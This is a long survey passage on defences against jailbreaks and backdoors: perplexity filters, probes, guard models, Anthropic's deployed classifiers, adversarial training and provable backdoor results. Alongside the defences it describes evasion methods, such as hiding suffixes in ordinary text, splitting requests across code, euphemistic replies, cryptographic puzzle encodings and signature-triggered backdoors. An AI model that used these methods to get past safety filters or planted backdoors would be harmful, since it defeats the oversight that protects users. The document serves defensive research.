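Purification fails when a jailbreak contains nothing to remove, or when the model would answer the undisguised request anyway. A detector can block a harmful request whether or not it is disguised, and training can change how the model responds to it. Both require distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, which is harder than distinguishing altered images from unaltered ones because, for example, a toxicology student and a poisoner may ask almost the same question.

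### Improbable text

A perplexity filter blocks prompts that are improbable according to a language model. For a prompt of $n$ tokens $w_1,\dots,w_n$, the perplexity is

$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i\mid w_{<i})\Big).$$

Suppose ordinary text has an average log-probability of −3 per token, a perplexity of about 20, and a 20-token nonsense suffix averages −9, a perplexity of about 8,100. If an attacker puts the suffix after 480 tokens of ordinary text, the perplexity of the whole prompt is only about 26. A windowed filter checks short stretches separately, so it would still measure a perplexity of about 8,100 on the suffix.

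*Baseline Defenses* tested whole-prompt and windowed perplexity filters against an attacker who also minimised perplexity during the suffix search. At the strongest setting that still left the attack effective, almost every suffix passed the whole-prompt filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one.

Readable jailbreaks easily pass perplexity filters. *TrapSuffix* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared thirteen defences against five suffix attacks. On Vicuna, a perplexity filter reduced GCG's success rate from 71% to 9%, but AutoDAN's stayed at 49% and that of an attack based on simulated annealing at 77%. Google's report *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found the same pattern for instructions planted in emails. It also warns that the filter may block code, web addresses and mathematics because they naturally have high perplexity.

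*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) examined 21 attacked inputs and found that the attack had raised the average perplexity of only nine. Perplexity also varied so much between inputs that any threshold would cause many errors. The paper considers a perplexity filter useful only alongside other defences. The filter adds little computation, because the chat model calculates token probabilities anyway.

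### Gradients and disagreeing answers

GradSafe, by Xie and colleagues, examines the chat model's gradients. It computes how the weights would have to change to make the model more likely to begin its reply with "Sure". For harmful prompts, these changes tend to point in similar directions in certain parts of the network, which the defender identifies from a few examples. If $P$ is the set of those parts, $g_p(x)$ the new prompt's gradient in part $p$, and $\bar g_p$ the average gradient for known harmful prompts, the score is

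$$\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\cos\big(g_p(x),\,\bar g_p\big).$$

JailGuard applies the idea behind feature squeezing to chat models. It makes several altered copies of an input, has the model answer each, and flags the input if the answers differ too much. The method relies on jailbreaks being more fragile than honest requests.

*Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested both detectors on five jailbreaks that use images. On LLaVA, the version of GradSafe that needs no jailbreaks for training had an AUROC of 0.056 to 1.0, depending on the attack. An AUROC of 0.056 means that harmless inputs score higher than attacks about 94% of the time. Reversing the scores would make the detector work on that attack but fail on the others.

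JailGuard's AUROC on LLaVA averaged 0.73 across the five attacks. When Liang and colleagues replaced the harmless inputs with questions from a harder benchmark, the average fell to 0.48, no better than chance, probably because the model's answers to hard questions vary even without an attack. JailGuard also took 15 seconds per input, compared with less than one second for GradSafe.

### Traces in the layers

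Liang and colleagues' own detector, Learning to Detect, never sees a jailbreak during training:

1. Collect 100 pairs of safe and plainly harmful requests, each with a matching image.
2. For each layer of the vision-language model, train a linear classifier to estimate from the layer's activations the probability that a request is harmful.
3. Join the probabilities from all layers where this works well into one vector $s$.
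4. Train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, on the vectors of 320 safe requests.
5. Flag a new input if the reconstruction error $\|\hat{s}-s\|^2$ is large.

A linear classifier of this kind is called a probe. Jailbreaks lowered the estimated probability of harm, but in the intermediate layers it stayed higher than for safe inputs. Suppose a jailbreak gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 in three layers. The autoencoder has learned that safe inputs stay near 0.05, so it might reconstruct these values as 0.05, 0.04 and 0.04. The summed squared error is then about 0.44, even though the last layer looks nearly normal.

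On LLaVA, the AUROC was at least 0.9997 for all five attacks. When a simple threshold for each layer replaced the autoencoder, the average AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.88 on the three models tested. The detector took 0.25 to 0.62 seconds per input.

The near-perfect result depends partly on the choice of harmless inputs. With the more demanding questions, the lowest AUROC was 0.964 on LLaVA and 0.891 on CogVLM. Both sets contain general questions about images, so neither tests how the detector treats honest questions about drugs, weapons or crime. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test attacks designed to manipulate the model's internal representations. An attacker with the weights could add the reconstruction error to the attack's loss, as Carlini and Wagner did against detectors of adversarial images.

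### Guard models

A guard model, such as Meta's Llama Guard, is a separate model trained to classify prompts, replies or both as safe or unsafe. In the comparison by Du and colleagues, the five suffix attacks succeeded 53% of the time on average without a defence. The rate fell to 26% when Llama Guard checked the prompts, and to below 1% with WildGuard or GuardReasoner. WildGuard took 2.3 seconds per prompt, while GuardReasoner, which reasons before it decides, took more than ten seconds. The comparison does not report how many harmless prompts these guards block.

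Feng and colleagues measured refusals in their 2026 comparison of ten audio-language models, using 100 harmless spoken requests. They tested a defensive system prompt and VoiceShield, a guard built on the speech recogniser Whisper.

| Attack | No defence | VoiceShield | Defensive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain harmful request) | 0.071 | 0.044 | 0.003 |
| Jailbreak prompt read aloud | 0.176 | 0.004 | 0.073 |
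| Role-play or fiction | 0.376 | 0.162 | 0.097 |
| Request hidden among harmless content | 0.165 | 0.152 | 0.093 |
| Voice varied, 20 attempts | 0.458 | 0.441 | 0.098 |
| Sound altered, 20 attempts | 0.223 | 0.189 | 0.022 |
| *Harmless requests refused* | 0.171 | 0.307 | 0.461 |

VoiceShield stopped almost all jailbreak prompts read aloud but did little when the attacker varied the voice, because the attack then succeeds if VoiceShield misses even one of the 20 versions that would work. The defensive prompt worked better than VoiceShield against every attack except the jailbreak prompts read aloud, but with it the models refused nearly half of the harmless requests.

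The models refused 17.1% of harmless requests without a defence and 30.7% with VoiceShield, so VoiceShield must have blocked about 16% of the harmless requests they would otherwise have answered. The harmless requests in this benchmark cover similar topics to the harmful ones, so the rate would probably be lower in everyday use, though even a much lower rate can be a problem.

### When attacks are rare

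Suppose a service receives a million requests, 100 of which are attacks. A detector that catches 95% of attacks with a 1% false positive rate flags 95 attacks and 9,999 harmless requests, so fewer than 1% of the flagged requests are attacks. The false positive rate would have to fall to roughly 0.01% for about half of the flagged requests to be attacks.

Even when Liang and colleagues allowed a 1% false positive rate, most of the older detectors caught few attacks, often almost none. A provider can reduce this problem by sending flagged requests to a more accurate classifier instead of refusing them immediately.

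### Anthropic's deployed classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Anthropic, which protects Claude models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An earlier system checked prompts and replies separately. Attackers evaded it by scattering a request across a piece of software for the model to reassemble, or by having the model call chemicals "food flavourings" in its reply. The new *exchange classifier* checks the reply together with the prompt as the model writes.

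Running a separate language model on every exchange takes a lot of computation, so the system first uses a probe. At each token $t$, the probe turns the activations of all layers, $\psi_t$, into a score

$$z_t = W^{\top}\psi_t + b .$$

During training, the scores are averages over 16 tokens, so one unusual token cannot condemn a whole conversation. Each training conversation has a single label, although the probe scores every token. Two conversations may begin with the same harmless sentence and only one turn harmful later. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 on the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by weighting the loss at each token by

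$$w_t=\frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'}\exp(\bar z_{t'}/\tau)} ,$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score and $\tau=1$. If the scores at three points are −4, −4 and 3, the last point gets 99.8% of the weight. The probe can therefore treat the opening as harmless without a penalty. In a conversation labelled harmless, a confident false alarm gets almost all the weight.

The probe reuses activations that the chat model computes anyway. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate 377,000 operations per token for a probe and 8 billion for a small separate classifier. In the final system, the probe sent 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and decisions on that traffic combined both scores. The probe and the classifier complement each other because their scores on jailbreak attempts are less alike than those of two separate classifiers.

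Anthropic paid people to look for jailbreaks that would work on eight weapons-related questions. The table counts the jailbreaks that got answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | Computation | Serious jailbreaks | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
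| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is large, but the evidence for greater robustness is weaker because there were few serious jailbreaks. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about four serious jailbreaks on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. The three newer systems together had eight in 993,000 attempts, and the oldest system's rate would have produced about 19, so some improvement is likely. The systems also protected different models, and Anthropic changed the questions and payments between some tests.

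The paper's introduction presents the 0.05% refusal rate as a large improvement on the 0.38% published for the first version of these classifiers. The improvement over the oldest system in the table is much smaller. A rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals in a million requests. If only 100 of the million are attacks, at least 400 of the refusals are mistakes.

According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also uses two stages, but its first stage detects sensitive topics such as biology rather than jailbreak attempts. A prompt that hides the user's intent but not its topic would still trigger the more thorough second check.

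### Training the model to resist

Adversarial training carries over from images to chat models if the correct answer to a harmful request is a refusal. With $a(x)$ for a request $x$ disguised by attack $a$, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\sum_{x}\,\max_{a\in A}\,L\big(f_\theta(a(x)),\,y_{\text{refuse}}\big)+L_{\text{ordinary}} .$$

$L_{\text{ordinary}}$, the loss on harmless requests, discourages the model from refusing everything. The main difficulty is the set $A$. Jailbreaks have no perturbation budget to define it, so the defender trains on known attacks and hopes the resistance generalises. Searching for a new suffix for every training example would also take too much computation.

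Latent adversarial training replaces the disguise with a perturbation $\delta$ of the model's internal activations. Like BEEAR, the backdoor defence, it alternates between two steps. The search for a perturbation that makes the model comply is

$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x;\delta),\,y_{\text{comply}}\big),$$

and the defender then trains the model to refuse despite $\delta^*$, again with a loss on harmless requests. Activations are continuous, so a few gradient steps are enough. In principle, the training covers any wording that shifts the activations in a similar way. But a real jailbreak may shift them further than $\epsilon$, and some perturbations in the training may correspond to no possible prompt.

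Feng and colleagues report that Alexos and colleagues trained a speech model on harmful recordings with computed perturbations, which made it safer than ordinary safety training did. Such training needs a lot of data and computation, so it is harder to repeat for every new model.

Circuit breakers, by Zou and colleagues, do not train the model towards a particular refusal. They disrupt the internal representations that it needs to write a harmful answer. With $h_0$ for the activations of a frozen copy of the original model and $h_\theta$ for those of the new one, the loss is

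$$\alpha\,\max\!\big(0,\;\cos(h_\theta(x_{\text{harm}}),\,h_0(x_{\text{harm}}))\big)+\beta\,\|h_\theta(x_{\text{ok}})-h_0(x_{\text{ok}})\|_2 .$$

The first term pushes the activations for harmful exchanges away from their original direction, much as RVPT does with CLIP's features. The second term keeps the activations for harmless exchanges where they were. A suffix that forces the model to begin with "Sure" may then be of little use to the attacker, because the model's output becomes incoherent when it reaches the harmful part. However, if the harmless examples include no questions on sensitive topics, the training may also disrupt harmless answers on those topics.

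### Protective prompts

A defender can also leave the weights alone and optimise a piece of text that goes into every prompt. RPO, as Nasr and colleagues describe it, uses gradients to find a text that prevents harmful answers, and trains it on earlier jailbreaks and on new automated attacks. This is adversarial training with the protective text $p$ in place of the weights:

$$\min_{p}\;\sum_x\,\max_{a\in A}\,L\big(f(p,\,a(x)),\,y_{\text{refuse}}\big).$$

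*SHIELD* (Ren, Dras and Naseem, 2025) chooses the text to add to a request by classification instead of optimisation. A model such as GPT-5-mini sorts each request to a vision-language model into one of 45 categories, and SHIELD adds instructions for that category. For a question about hacking, the instructions rule out attack code but allow general security advice.

SHIELD lowered the jailbreak rate on only three of the five models that Ren and colleagues tested, although they describe the improvement as consistent. The rate fell from 71% to 52% on LLaVA-1.6 but rose from 6% to 12% on Llama 3.2. Without SHIELD, Llama 3.2 gave irrelevant or meaningless replies to 73% of the harmful requests. SHIELD halved that share, so the model both refused and complied more often. When the harmful request was written inside an image, the jailbreak rate on Qwen2 rose from 66% to 86%. The effect of a protective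 prompt therefore depends on the model's ability to follow it.

### Traps for the suffix search

Du and colleagues' method, TrapSuffix (later renamed Snare), fine-tunes a model to mislead the attacker's search. The defender starts with 100 rare *trap* tokens and trains a small add-on to the weights so that suffixes containing these tokens look promising to an attacker but do not work well. An attacker who succeeds anyway will often have used a trap token, which makes the prompt traceable.

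The training combines the ordinary language-modelling loss with four others. Let $\ell(S)$ be the attacker's loss for a random suffix $S$, and $\ell(S')$ the loss for the same suffix with a trap token in it. Two of the terms are

$$\max\big(0,\;\ell(S')-\ell(S)+0.42\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad 2-\ell(S') .$$

The left term makes the trap look better to the attacker than its neighbours. If a random suffix has a loss of 2.6 and the trap has a loss of 2.4, the penalty is 0.22, and it disappears once the gap reaches 0.42. The right term raises the trap's loss so that the trap does not produce a jailbreak. While the gap is too small, the trap's loss $\ell(S')$ cancels out of the sum, and training raises the random suffix's loss $\ell(S)$ instead. Together, the terms make both kinds of suffix less effective, which may protect the model as much as the traps do.

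Another term steers the attacker's gradient towards trap tokens, and the last makes the model answer trap suffixes with a harmless reply that is not a refusal. Some attacks stop as soon as a reply contains no refusal phrase, so these harmless replies make them stop too early. With the defence in place, 96% to 100% of the successes that AutoDAN detected this way were not real jailbreaks.

Du and colleagues claim in their abstract an average attack success rate below 0.01%, but the results in the paper are fractions, so their average of 0.01 means 1%. They also count a jailbreak as defended if they can trace it. Across 1,500 attacks, 124 produced a real jailbreak, and 109 of those were traceable. The model therefore gave a harmful answer about 8% of the time, which is still a large reduction from 53% without the defence.

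Tracing helps a provider investigate an attack, but it does not undo the harmful answer. To prevent the answer, the provider would have to block every prompt that contains a trap token. Du and colleagues set the tracing threshold at the 80th percentile of ordinary prompts, which was zero. This guarantees only that at least 80% of ordinary prompts contain no trap token, so blocking could reject up to 20% of prompts from honest users.

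None of 25 attacks succeeded when the attackers knew the trap tokens and avoided them, even with knowledge of every token, and a longer search did not help. This supports the idea that much of the protection does not come from the traps. But the test used GCG on Qwen2.5, where it succeeded only 28% of the time without a defence. Simulated annealing would have been a harder test, since it had succeeded 94% of the time on the same model.

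The effect on ordinary use is uncertain. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, accuracy fell by 0.7 points on Llama 3, 1.5 on Qwen2.5 and 4.2 on Vicuna. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Vicuna's accuracy rose from 8.8% to 26.2%. Guessing among four answers would give 25%, so the 8.8% is probably due to answers in the wrong format. In their main tests, Du and colleagues did not measure how often the models refused harmless requests. They also limit their claims to attacks that search for a suffix, which excludes role-play and persuasion.

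### Layers, monitoring and the attacker's cost

Most of the published defences that Nasr and colleagues re-evaluated in October 2025 failed against attackers who adapted to them. Defenders respond by combining several imperfect defences and trying to make attacks slower, more visible and less rewarding.

Combining defences helps most when they fail on different attacks. If two detectors each miss 5% of attacks independently, the pair misses 0.25%, but if they miss the same attacks, the pair misses 5%. This is why Anthropic's combination of a probe and a separate classifier is more promising than two similar classifiers. Each layer that can refuse a request by itself also adds its own false alarms.

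Monitoring can reveal an attacker through failed jailbreak attempts. Anthropic's testers made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours to find one serious jailbreak of the final system. A provider that investigates accounts with repeated alerts could interrupt such a search, although an attacker can spread it over many accounts. Monitoring does not help when the attacker develops the jailbreak on a copy of the model and needs only one attempt on the real service.

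Disguising a request can also make the answer less useful. Cunningham and colleagues applied two jailbreaks that had evaded the older classifiers to GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74% correctly without a disguise, 32% with one jailbreak and 49% with the other. The difference between the two jailbreaks suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

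Making jailbreaks take more time and effort deters some attackers more than others. In Feng and colleagues' tests, trying 20 voices took about 75 seconds per request instead of three, which would deter hardly anyone. The successful attack on Anthropic's final system took 30 hours, enough to discourage a casual user but not a determined group. Experts outside the paid programme also found jailbreaks that worked across many questions on the earlier two-stage system, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

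## How far does each family hold beyond the attacks it was built for?

Each family depends on an assumption about the attack. Detection requires a measurable difference between malicious and harmless samples. Optimisation requires future attacks to resemble those used in training, and purification requires the malicious part to be more fragile than the content around it. An attacker can violate these assumptions by switching to another kind of attack, even without knowing how the defence works.

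### Adversarial training against other perturbations

Zekai Wang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model on L-infinity perturbations of up to 8/255, which gave it much less protection against L2 and L1 attacks. Those attacks can change individual pixel values by more. The L-infinity limit keeps every value within about 0.03 of the original, on a scale from 0 to 1. An L2 budget of 1.0 lets the attacker change 16 values by 0.25 each, and an L1 budget of 12 allows 48 such changes. A change of 0.25 is about eight times as large as any in the model's training.

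Li and colleagues found the same pattern on SVHN and on ImageNet-100, which contains 100 of ImageNet's classes. The perturbation budgets for ImageNet-100 were 4/255 for L-infinity, 75 for L1 and 2.0 for L2, while SVHN had the same budgets as CIFAR-10. The adversarially trained models and ADBM had trained only on L-infinity perturbations.

| Data | Defence | Clean accuracy | L-infinity | L1 | L2 |
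|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Adversarial training | 95.6% | 64.0% | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| SVHN | DiffPure | 93.9% | 39.7% | 46.1% | 63.3% |
| SVHN | ADBM | 93.5% | 47.9% | 51.2% | 65.7% |
| ImageNet-100 | Adversarial training | 79.5% | 50.3% | 3.9% | 23.8% |
| ImageNet-100 | DiffPure | 77.3% | 22.2% | 55.5% | 58.4% |
| ImageNet-100 | ADBM | 79.5% | 25.2% | 58.6% | 61.3% |

Adversarial training is the right choice for a defender who knows that the attacker will use L-infinity perturbations, but it leaves the SVHN model almost unprotected against the other two norms.

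*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) reports a similar conflict on MNIST. Separate models can each become strongly robust to one norm, or to small rotations and shifts, but no single model in its tests was strongly robust to L-infinity, L1 and L2 together. Rotations and shifts are different again, because moving a digit by one pixel can turn the pixels at its edges from black to white even though the digit looks the same.

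The obvious remedy is to train on several norms at once. In one version, the defender uses whichever perturbation does the most damage to each image:

$$\min_\theta\;\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\;\max_{p\in\{1,2,\infty\}}\;\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon_p}\;L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y).$$

*Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021) tested such models on CIFAR-10 against attacks that none of the three norms describes. It counted an image as defended only if every attack failed on it. By that measure, the best models trained on several norms were almost twice as robust as the best of the others, with little loss of clean accuracy. Broader training therefore carries over to some unseen attacks, though the paper claims this only "to some extent".

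This matters when reading leaderboards, because they usually test one norm at a time. *RobustBench* (2020), which introduced the leaderboard of that name, warns that a good score does not guarantee safety in deployment, because the benchmark may not represent all realistic threats.

### Purifiers against unseen perturbations

DiffPure is not trained on attacks, so it has seen none of the three norms in training. ADBM is trained on attacks under one norm, yet it improves on DiffPure in every column of the table that reports results under attack. On ImageNet-100, the gain is about three percentage points under each norm.

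The purifiers' high scores under L2 depend partly on the budgets. On SVHN, changing every value by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 length of 1.74, while the L2 budget is 1.0. On ImageNet-100, the corresponding figures are 6.1 and 2.0. Random noise masks a shorter perturbation more easily, which may be why both purifiers do better under L2 than under L-infinity. A larger L2 budget would reduce their lead.

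Some purifiers generalise poorly. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues also tested a purifier by Shi and colleagues, whose accuracy was below 9% under all three norms. Another purifier, which uses a diffusion model to make the image more probable, averaged 17.7%. The adversarially trained model averaged 36.1%, despite its weakness outside L-infinity.

Li and colleagues then tested attacks that change images in other ways on ImageNet-100, with an attacker who didn't know about the purifier. Under PI-FGSM, which makes patch-like changes, the better of two adversarially trained models had 29.4% accuracy, compared with 38.4% for DiffPure and 42.7% for ADBM. Under Diff-PGD, which uses a diffusion model to craft the attack, the accuracies were 49.8%, 71.9% and 72.4%. Attackers who know about the purifier do much better, as Kassis and colleagues showed with smooth changes optimised against DiffPure.

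A purifier can also work with classifiers it wasn't trained with. Li and colleagues trained ADBM with one classifier and tested it with two others. Averaged over the three norms, it did almost as well as a version trained for the new classifier: 52.9% against 53.1% on a smaller network of the same type, and 43.2% against 45.1% on a vision transformer. An owner who replaces the classifier may therefore not need to retrain the purifier, whereas adversarial training has to be repeated for each new classifier.

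Purifying and classifying a CIFAR-10 image on Li and colleagues' graphics card takes 0.06 seconds with one denoising step and 4.4 seconds with 100. The purifier also needs its own network, which adds 104 million parameters to the classifier's 267 million.

### Backdoor defences across trigger types

Results for backdoor defences are hard to compare because each team chooses its own attacks, datasets and share of poisoned samples. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) provides a common test bed with 20 attacks, 32 defences, four datasets, four network designs and five poisoning rates. In its overlapping categories, 12 of the attacks have invisible triggers, 13 spread the trigger over the whole image, six adapt the trigger to each image, and five leave the poisoned images with plausible labels.

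*BackdoorBench* reports 11,492 attack-defence pairings, but running every combination would take 51,200 tests. An earlier version with 12 attacks and 16 defences also reported 11,492, so the count may leave out algorithms added later. Anyone using the benchmark to judge a defence would need to check which triggers it was tested against. Roughly two thirds of the defences also need some clean data, which a real defender may lack.

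Several training-set detectors assume that networks learn a trigger faster than they learn real objects. Hou and colleagues tested this by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with two triggers, a patch and a slight warping, and measuring attack success over the first ten epochs. When every triggered image had the same target label, attack success quickly approached 100%. When the target depended on the image's original class, attack success stayed below clean accuracy, and with random labels it was close to zero. In the last two cases, a detector that removes the fastest-learned samples could remove clean images and keep poisoned ones.

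IBD-PSC, which scales up the model's weights, caught a patch trigger when all poisoned images shared one target label, but mostly missed the same patch when the target label depended on the image's class. A benchmark therefore has to vary the target labels as well as the trigger.

Abbasi and colleagues likewise conclude that many older tools work mainly against reusable patches. They also describe attacks that prepare a seemingly harmless model so that flipping a single bit in the device's memory activates the backdoor. Filtering the training data can't prevent this, and scanning the model before deployment may be too early to detect it.

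Resistance to one kind of attack does not imply resistance to another. Wu and colleagues note in their 2023 survey that adversarial training may do little against backdoors from poisoned data. It uses small perturbations computed against the current model, whereas a backdoor trigger can be a large, visible object that the training data has linked to a label.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

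*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, proves under standard cryptographic assumptions that some backdoors will evade every efficient test, including future ones. Experiments can't show this because they cover only tests that already exist.

One construction uses a digital signature scheme. Such a scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking the signatures, and nobody can feasibly forge a signature without the secret key. In outline, a dishonest supplier of a speech recogniser could proceed as follows:

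1. Take an ordinary recogniser and add a check based on the public key.
2. Have the check look for a valid signature in the lowest bits of the recording, which hardly affect the sound.
3. If there is one, output "unlock the front door". Otherwise, output the ordinary transcript.

A customer who can only send recordings and read transcripts would have to submit a valid signature to notice any difference from the ordinary recogniser. An efficient test that found the backdoor this way could also forge signatures, which contradicts the assumption that no efficient method can forge them. The supplier has the secret key and can sign any recording.

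This proof covers customers who see only the model's outputs. Someone with the weights might notice the check, so the paper gives another construction for certain algorithms that learn from randomly chosen features. The supplier uses the agreed data and training algorithm but tampers with the random choices. The resulting model looks honestly trained even to someone who has all the weights and the training data. The proof for this construction does not extend to every way of training a neural network.

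An undetectable backdoor may still be removable. Discarding the lowest bits of every recording would destroy a signature stored there, although an attacker could store the signature in a form that survives rounding. A customer can also avoid the random-choice attack by training the model themselves, or by providing the random numbers and checking that the supplier used them.

Poisoning data gives an attacker less power than supplying the model. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence training only through the labels. If a model can learn to recognise the trigger from those labels, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and get a model that recognises it too. If the trigger's rule is too hard for any efficient learner, the poisoned model cannot learn it either.

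Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using triggers that depended on a secret key. The attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together when the key was simple, but both stayed at chance when the key was based on a hard cryptographic problem.

The defender's half of this argument has limited practical use because it assumes that the defender already has many labelled examples of triggered inputs, which defenders usually lack. A defender who can recognise the malicious output could also test an input by running the backdoored model in isolation, without reconstruction. The limit on the attacker is more informative, because it implies that poisoned labels alone can't plant a trigger as hard to learn as a signature. This limit doesn't cover attackers who edit weights, control the random choices or optimise the poisoned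 inputs themselves.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) show in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a defender can sometimes provably weaken or remove a backdoor without detecting it. Their techniques draw on *random self-reducibility*, the property that the answer for one input can be computed from the answers for other, random inputs.

Suppose the inputs are the digits 0 to 9, and the correct label $f(x)$ is the last digit of $3x$. The correct label for 4 is 2, but a backdoored model answers 9. For any digit $r$,

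$$f(x) = f(x+r)-f(r) \pmod{10}.$$

The defender draws $r$ at random, say 5, and queries the model on 9 and 5 instead of 4. The model outputs 7 and 5, and their difference, 2, is the correct label.

The defence works because each question, taken alone, is a random digit. The attacker can choose the triggered input, but not the questions the defender derives from it. If the model is wrong on a share $q$ of all inputs, the chance that at least one of the two answers is wrong is at most $2q$, which is 20% here. Repeating the procedure and taking the most common result therefore makes an error unlikely.

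The method needs only the model's outputs, so it also applies to models whose weights are secret. But it depends on the structure of the correct labels. No known formula gives the label of a dog photograph from the labels of random images, so these guarantees don't carry over to ordinary photo classification. Purifiers also query the model on a changed input, but they rely on the change preserving the label.

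### Why no filter can catch every harmful prompt

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) examines language models protected by separate filters on prompts and replies. It finds that both kinds of filtering face computational barriers under standard cryptographic assumptions.

A filter usually has less computing time than the model it protects, and an attacker could exploit this. Suppose the attacker encodes a request in a puzzle that takes a minute to solve, but the filter has only a second. If the encoding is secure, the filter cannot tell a harmful request from a harmless one in the same kind of puzzle, so it has to pass both or block both. The model takes the full minute, decodes the request and may answer it. If the attacker also asks for an encoded reply, the output filter has the same problem.

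A provider could block everything that looks encoded, though this would hinder people who work with ciphers or compressed data. The attacker would then need to hide the puzzle in ordinary-looking text. The attack also requires a model that can solve the puzzle and will answer the request hidden in it.

The result applies only to filters that treat the model as a black box. It does not cover Anthropic's probe, which reads the model's internal activations and might detect the harmful request once the model has decoded it. The result also does not establish how many real attackers would find such prompts. Filters can still stop most attempts, but a provider cannot expect a small external filter to stop all of them.

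### When do several defences add up?

A defender who doesn't trust any one method alone can combine several, and the result depends on how they are connected. In Li and colleagues' tests, a CIFAR-10 classifier has 97.0% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy without a defence, and 92.5% and 42.2% with DiffPure. A hypothetical detector added to this setup might flag 90% of attacks and 5% of clean images, with errors independent of the purifier's.

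| Arrangement | Clean images classified correctly | Attacks that succeed | Attacks that succeed if they evade the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purify everything | 92.5% | 57.8% | 57.8% |
| Purify only flagged images | 96.8% | 62.0% | 100% |
| Reject flagged images, purify the rest | 87.9% | 5.8% | 57.8% |

Purifying only flagged images preserves clean accuracy, but an attacker who evades the detector faces no further defence. Rejecting flagged images and purifying the rest forces the attacker to beat both defences, but more clean images are then rejected or misclassified.

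The 5.8% relies on independent errors. If two defences miss shares $m_1$ and $m_2$ of attacks, and their misses have correlation $\rho$, the share that gets past both is

$$m_1m_2+\rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)} .$$

If two defences each miss 5% of attacks and their misses are independent, both miss the same attack 0.25% of the time. That rate rises to 1.2% if the correlation between their misses is 0.2, and to 2.6% if it is 0.5.

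An attacker who knows both defences in a combination can search for inputs that defeat them together, as Carlini and Wagner did with a classifier and its detector. Feature squeezing also failed, although it combines several ways of simplifying the input. Adding a weak defence can even make a classifier less robust, as DiffPure did to an adversarially trained one in Lee and Kim's tests.

Attackers can also combine methods. Abbasi and colleagues describe AdvTrojan, a backdoor that activates only when the input also contains an adversarial perturbation. It can bypass defences that check for only backdoors or only perturbations, because neither works alone.

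The best evidence for combining detection with purification comes from DataElixir, which purifies and relabels the poisoned training images it finds. It left far fewer working backdoors than activation clustering or spectral signatures, which only remove suspicious samples. DataElixir's detector was also better, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from purifying.

For speech, Wen and colleagues describe a method by Zhu and colleagues that detects poisoned recordings, purifies them and repairs the model. If detection misses a trigger, the repaired model may no longer respond to it, which makes the method sounder than detection alone. Wen and colleagues give no figures for the method, and they warn that real-time audio systems have little time left for defences after running the model.

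Defences are more likely to fail independently when they use different information, especially information the attacker doesn't control. A camera that films the speaker adds more protection to a voice assistant than a second analysis of the same recording. Acting at different times also helps. A backdoor attacker who poisons data has to get past a training-set filter and later an input purifier, and can't revise the trigger after training.

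Evading one defence can also make an attack easier for another to detect. Peri and colleagues added noise to spoken requests, which forced adaptive attackers to use much louder perturbations. A detector for loud background noise might catch those, although it would need its own test against adaptive attackers and might reject requests from people in noisy rooms.

Combined defences are also easier to get past if the system reveals which one stopped an attempt. If two independent defences each let 5% of attempts through, an attacker guessing at random needs about 400 attempts to get past both. With that feedback, an attacker who can separately adjust the parts of the attack that matter to each defence needs about 20 attempts for each, or 40 in all. Returning the same refusal whichever defence responds makes the search harder.

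### The three families compared

The costs below vary widely within each family, so the table gives typical requirements and a few of the measured figures.

| | Sample detection | Optimisation | Input purification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The input and usually the model's outputs; some methods also need its activations or the training data | The weights or control of training, usually with clean data | The input and a separate purifier; usually no access to the model's weights |
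| Cost before use | From setting a threshold to training a throwaway model on suspect data | About 11 times ordinary training for ten-step adversarial training; less for most backdoor repairs | Little with a ready-made purifier; extra training for one such as ADBM |
| Cost per input | Almost nothing for a probe; several model runs for methods that compare answers | Usually none | 0.06 to 4.4 seconds for a small image, including classification; at least one extra model call for most text rewriters |
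| Harm to clean inputs | Rejects some harmless inputs | Lowers accuracy or makes a chat model refuse too often | Blurs detail, distorts sound or changes the meaning of text |
| Change of attack that defeats it | The attacker removes the difference that the detector measures | The attacker uses a perturbation, trigger or disguise unlike those in training | The attacker puts the malicious part into content that the purifier preserves |
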